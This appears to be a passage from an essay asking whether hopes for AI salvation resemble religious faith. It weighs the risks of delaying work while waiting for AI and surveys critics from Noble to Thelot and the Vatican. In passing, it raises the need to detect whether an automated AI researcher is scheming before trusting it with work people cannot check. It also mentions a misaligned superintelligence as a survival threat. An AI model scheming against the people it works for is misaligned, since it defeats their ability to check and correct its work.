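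This arithmetic also treats each task on its own. Twenty ministries might each accept a 5% risk of failure to save money, and each would be right by that measure. But if they are all waiting for the same AI, there is a 5% chance that all twenty fail together, and then no ministry would have resources left to help another. Almost nobody could tell a 5% risk from a 15% one in advance, and people who want the saving have a motive to choose the lower number.

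Alignment research is a harder case. AI companies can expect to save money by waiting, since automated researchers already cost far less per hour than human ones. But if the loss from a failure is 10,000 instead of 100, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of failure by less than 0.09 percentage points. Carlsmith could reply that people working alone might fail too, so AI's help could lower the risk. That is a good reason to use AI once it can do the work reliably, but not for people to do less until then.

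Some of the research can wait more safely than the rest. A company loses little by leaving a known fault in a small model for an AI to fix next year, as long as it can measure the result and doesn't release the model before then. But it must learn how to tell whether its first AI researcher is scheming before it hands over any work that people can't check. If AI arrived five years early, people would have more time to use its help on climate change, but five fewer years to decide whether to trust it.

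## Is the hope a form of religious faith, and would that count against it?

Some critics think that people who wait for AI to rescue them are repeating an old religious story, in which the world is broken and a far greater mind will come to end death and poverty. Three books make this comparison at length, each using different evidence.

David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers had continued a religious project. Medieval Christians believed that Adam lost his likeness to God and his command of nature at the Fall, and from the ninth century some of them thought the practical arts could help recover both. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that faith could partly repair the loss of innocence, and that the arts and sciences could partly repair the loss of command over nature. Noble traced the idea through nuclear weapons, spaceflight,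 genetic engineering and AI, where he found researchers who hoped to free the mind from the mortal body. His evidence is strongest for the early centuries, when men like Bacon stated their hopes in religious terms. Many modern engineers would give other reasons for their work.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He found the same expectations in both: escape from a world divided between good and bad, a new and perfect world, and a new body that doesn't die. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a computer that runs a copy of the person's mind. Kurzweil also expects intelligence to spread until the whole universe becomes intelligent, which comes close to the idea of an all-knowing mind. Geraci also interviewed AI researchers and argued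 that such visions helped the field win attention and money.

Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, gives more recent examples in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which Henry Farrell reviewed favorably in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). Becker begins with Yudkowsky, who has looked forward to "perfect health, immortality" and thinks people lack ambition if they picture less than a mansion with robot servants for everybody. Becker calls this an "ideology of technological salvation", in which people need only align the AI and avoid the apocalypse, and technology will do the rest. He thinks it lets people ignore physical limits and the difficult political choices those limits force on everyone.

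Altman gave another example in 2023, when he told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's one real product was "magic intelligence in the sky". Remarks like these show how some prominent people talk, but not how many of the thousands of engineers at AI companies think this way.

### What religious writers say

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved, observes that some people now turn to AI for meaning. It says that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry. The Psalms mock idols that have mouths but can't speak, and the note says AI may be more seductive because it can speak, or seems to. It adds that anyone who worships AI is really worshipping humanity, since people built it and trained it on human writing.

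In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), is more concerned that people will surrender their judgement to AI. He warns against "naive and unquestioning reliance" on it as an all-knowing friend and an "oracle" of all advice. He expects people who avoid the effort of thinking to become worse at it, and he compares handing over one's mind to a machine to burying one's talents, as the servant does in the parable. He wants people to guide the technology and to check what an AI tells them against other sources, but he doesn't ask companies to stop developing it.

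Leo returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. At its launch in May 2026 Cardinal Fernandez (2026) quoted its conclusion that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed". The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) spoke of people who react to the present crisis by "striving to become our own gods". Two months earlier the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, had warned that total trust in technology could replace the living God with a "virtual God", as Mares (2026) reported. In *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), the commission looks to God's grace to overcome human limits.

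These writers don't accept that the hope for AI is a version of their own faith. *In Tech We Trust?* (2025), an article in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, contrasts Christian hope with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to escape their biological limits. Christians expect to be given salvation together, while transhumanists hope to achieve it by their own efforts and mostly as individuals, even if they mean to offer it to everyone.

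In The Christian Century's *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises*, the columnist Colton Bernasol argues that the industry is sacrificing workers as well as the environment. He describes a seminary lecture on AI where the chatbot picked up its own voice from the loudspeakers and broke down. While the lecturer struggled to fix it, an audience member explained that AI would let everybody be a manager. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, on the website Patheos, religionprof (2026) worries less that AI will rebel than that people will treat "the work of their hands as divine".

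The charge of idolatry means little to someone who doesn't believe in God. But Leo's worry about judgement doesn't depend on theology, and it has experimental support. Most people in Shaw and Nave's study accepted an AI's faulty reasoning on puzzles they could have checked.

The worry about sacrifice also applies without religion. People reasonably give things up for the future, for instance by paying taxes to build a sewer. This becomes a problem when the promised benefit is so large that it outweighs any sacrifice. Farrell describes philosophers who ask whether future people should count as much as the living, and who imagine quadrillions of them. Suppose a project raises the chance of a future with a quadrillion people by one in a billion. Its expected benefit is a million lives (10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹), so by this calculation it is better than saving 900,000 people today for certain. But nobody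 can measure a change of one in a billion, and the project might just as easily lower the chance by that much. The mistake is using an invented probability to decide who loses a job or a life now, not counting future people.

### Do hope and doom both serve the industry?

Secular critics complain instead that promises of paradise and warnings of extinction both make AI and its builders look more important than they are. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has trained the public to see its leaders as geniuses so gifted that whatever they build must be dangerous. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger supported his warning, journalists hardly asked what the two men based it on, because they assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

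Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call the industry's boosters and its doomers two sides of the same coin, because both assume that an enormously powerful AI is coming.

But the story is older than the AI companies. Good warned of extinction in 1959, and Ball himself points to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out the year before OpenAI was founded. On Farrell's account, people who already believed the story set up OpenAI and persuaded rich backers that the matter was urgent. The story then reached governments. Farrell says, citing private conversations, that senior people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. The story has still brought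 the companies money and influence. They also hold most of the data on what their best models can do, which makes it hard for outsiders to contradict them.

Hope fits a company's interests much better than fear does. Investors and customers like to hear about cures for cancer. Talk of extinction may make a product seem powerful, and strict rules may keep out small rivals, but such talk also attracts regulators and gives employees a reason to leave. Self-interest therefore explains Altman's promise to his investors quite well, but it rather poorly explains some of the loudest warnings, which come from people with little to gain from the industry's success. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and MIRI wants the companies to stop.

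A claim can be both profitable and true. Drug companies make money by saying that their pills work, and regulators respond by demanding a trial. Ball thinks the real dispute is about framing, not probabilities. He is right that people who treat progress in AI as a law of nature forget to ask whether anyone should build it. But anyone who wants to know whether AI can cure a disease or cause a catastrophe still needs to know how likely each outcome is.

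### What a resemblance can prove

In *The AI Apocalypse*, the designer and writer Ruby Thelot (2026) sets out six stages that most prophecies of a transformed world share, and matches each to the story people tell about AI. Thelot concludes that because the new prophecy resembles the old ones, its warnings are less important for policy and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. Wikipedia lists more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world.

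One way to test this argument is to try the six stages on something that really happened.

| Thelot's stage | The story about AI | The history of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| A spoiled world | Flawed minds in mortal bodies | A disease that killed about three in ten of those who caught it |
| Prophecy | AI will set people free | Jenner predicts in 1801 that vaccination will wipe out smallpox |
| Tribulation | Lost jobs and social upheaval | Some 300 million deaths in the twentieth century |
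| Threat to survival | A misaligned superintelligence | Epidemics that destroy whole communities |
| Intervention | A researcher solves alignment | Health workers vaccinate around the last outbreaks |
| Utopia | Abundance and digital life | No natural case since 1977 |

The stages fit the history of smallpox loosely, and some of the worst epidemics came before Jenner, but they fit AI loosely too. Thelot's own example of a secular intervention is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment. Nobody would ignore an astronomer's warning because it resembled the Book of Revelation. Almost any account of a serious danger that people might overcome will follow these stages.

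The Vatican doesn't draw Thelot's conclusion either. In *Antiqua et nova*, its officials write that the danger some AI researchers call existential "demands serious attention", although they consider misuse by malicious people more pressing. The Church has dealt with apocalyptic prophecy for two thousand years, and it evidently doesn't think the resemblance settles the question.

Farrell compares these hopes to those of the alchemists, who promised the Emperor Rudolf II gold and long life. They failed, but in 1980 physicists in California did turn tiny amounts of bismuth into gold, at a cost far above its value. So the age of a wish doesn't prove that it can't come true. Farrell adds that Becker doesn't consider the visions stupid, and that without them the first breakthroughs in AI might never have happened.

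The resemblance to religion can still be some evidence against the hope, because people may be readier to believe a false forecast if it is comforting. Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasts of great technological change are right, and that people describe 30% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones in religious-sounding terms. That makes 6 right and 48 wrong religious-sounding forecasts, so such a forecast has about an 11% chance of being right, compared with 20% for all the forecasts. Suppose also that 80% of right forecasts and only 5% of wrong ones would pass a technical test. A religious-sounding forecast that passed would then have a 67% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but a good test will usually be stronger evidence than a forecast's style.

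AI has passed some hard tests. Farrell wrote in June 2025 that he, like most members of a leading association of AI researchers, doubted that current methods would soon lead to a self-improving general intelligence. Seventeen months later an AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A computer has checked the proof, so hope in AI rests on more than blind faith, though this AI isn't the kind Farrell had in mind and the proof isn't evidence that AI could make people immortal.

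### Which claims could fail?

A more useful question than whether a claim sounds religious is what would make its believers give it up.

| Claim | Date attached | How it has fared, or could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity will have a machine oracle (Good, 1962) | 1978 | Failed |
| AI will surpass human intelligence (the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, 1993) | Between 2005 and 2030 | Fails if there is no such AI by the end of 2030 |
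| AI will make important discoveries (Altman, 2025) | Within two years | Came true in 2026, at least in mathematics |
| AI could cure most major diseases (Amodei, September 2026) | Five to ten years | In trouble if most have no cure in late 2036 |
| A general AI will tell OpenAI how to repay its investors (Altman, 2019) | None | Can't fail while OpenAI is still building it |
| AI is the better bet for solving climate change (Schmidt, 2024) | None | Can't fail while a better AI is on the way |

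Amodei's claim became easier to test once he stopped counting from the arrival of powerful AI, because a deadline counted from an undated event has no fixed date. But because he used the word "could," he might still defend the claim in 2036 by saying that AI would have found the cures if governments had let it.

Some beliefs survive a failed prediction. The American preacher William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some of them decided that the date had been right and that Christ had begun a new task in heaven, where nobody could see it. A forecaster who moves a date may just be responding to new evidence, as forecasters should. People can also give up the hope, as Good had by 1998. But if every disappointment leads to a later date and never to less confidence, or if "general intelligence" gets a new meaning whenever a model falls short, the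 claim no longer depends on evidence.

A belief is even harder to correct when people are discouraged from questioning it. In 2010 a LessWrong user suggested that a future AI might torment anybody who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which was unusual for a site where people argue about nearly everything. The ban mainly made the idea famous. Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle now. Nobody outside OpenAI can test Altman's story that a model gave the company good advice, whereas dozens of people tested the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which anyone with a suitable computer could do.

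### What the builders reply

Amodei has rejected the religious view of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he warned about leaders who talk like prophets and called it dangerous to see practical technological goals as essentially religious. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he objected to people who think about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way. He did take the title of the first essay from a poem in which machines watch over humanity, so the religious view has some attraction for him. But he also gave reasons for his hopes and listed obstacles to them, and a reader can dispute these without questioning his faith.

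His colleague Christopher Olah, another founder of Anthropic, joined the Pope for the launch of the encyclical and acknowledged that companies like his need moral help, as Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish report in *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*. Olah would have had less reason to attend if he believed his company was building a saviour.

These replies answer the charge of worship better than the charge of dependence. People can rely far too much on a machine without revering it, as some drivers have done when following satnav directions into a lake.
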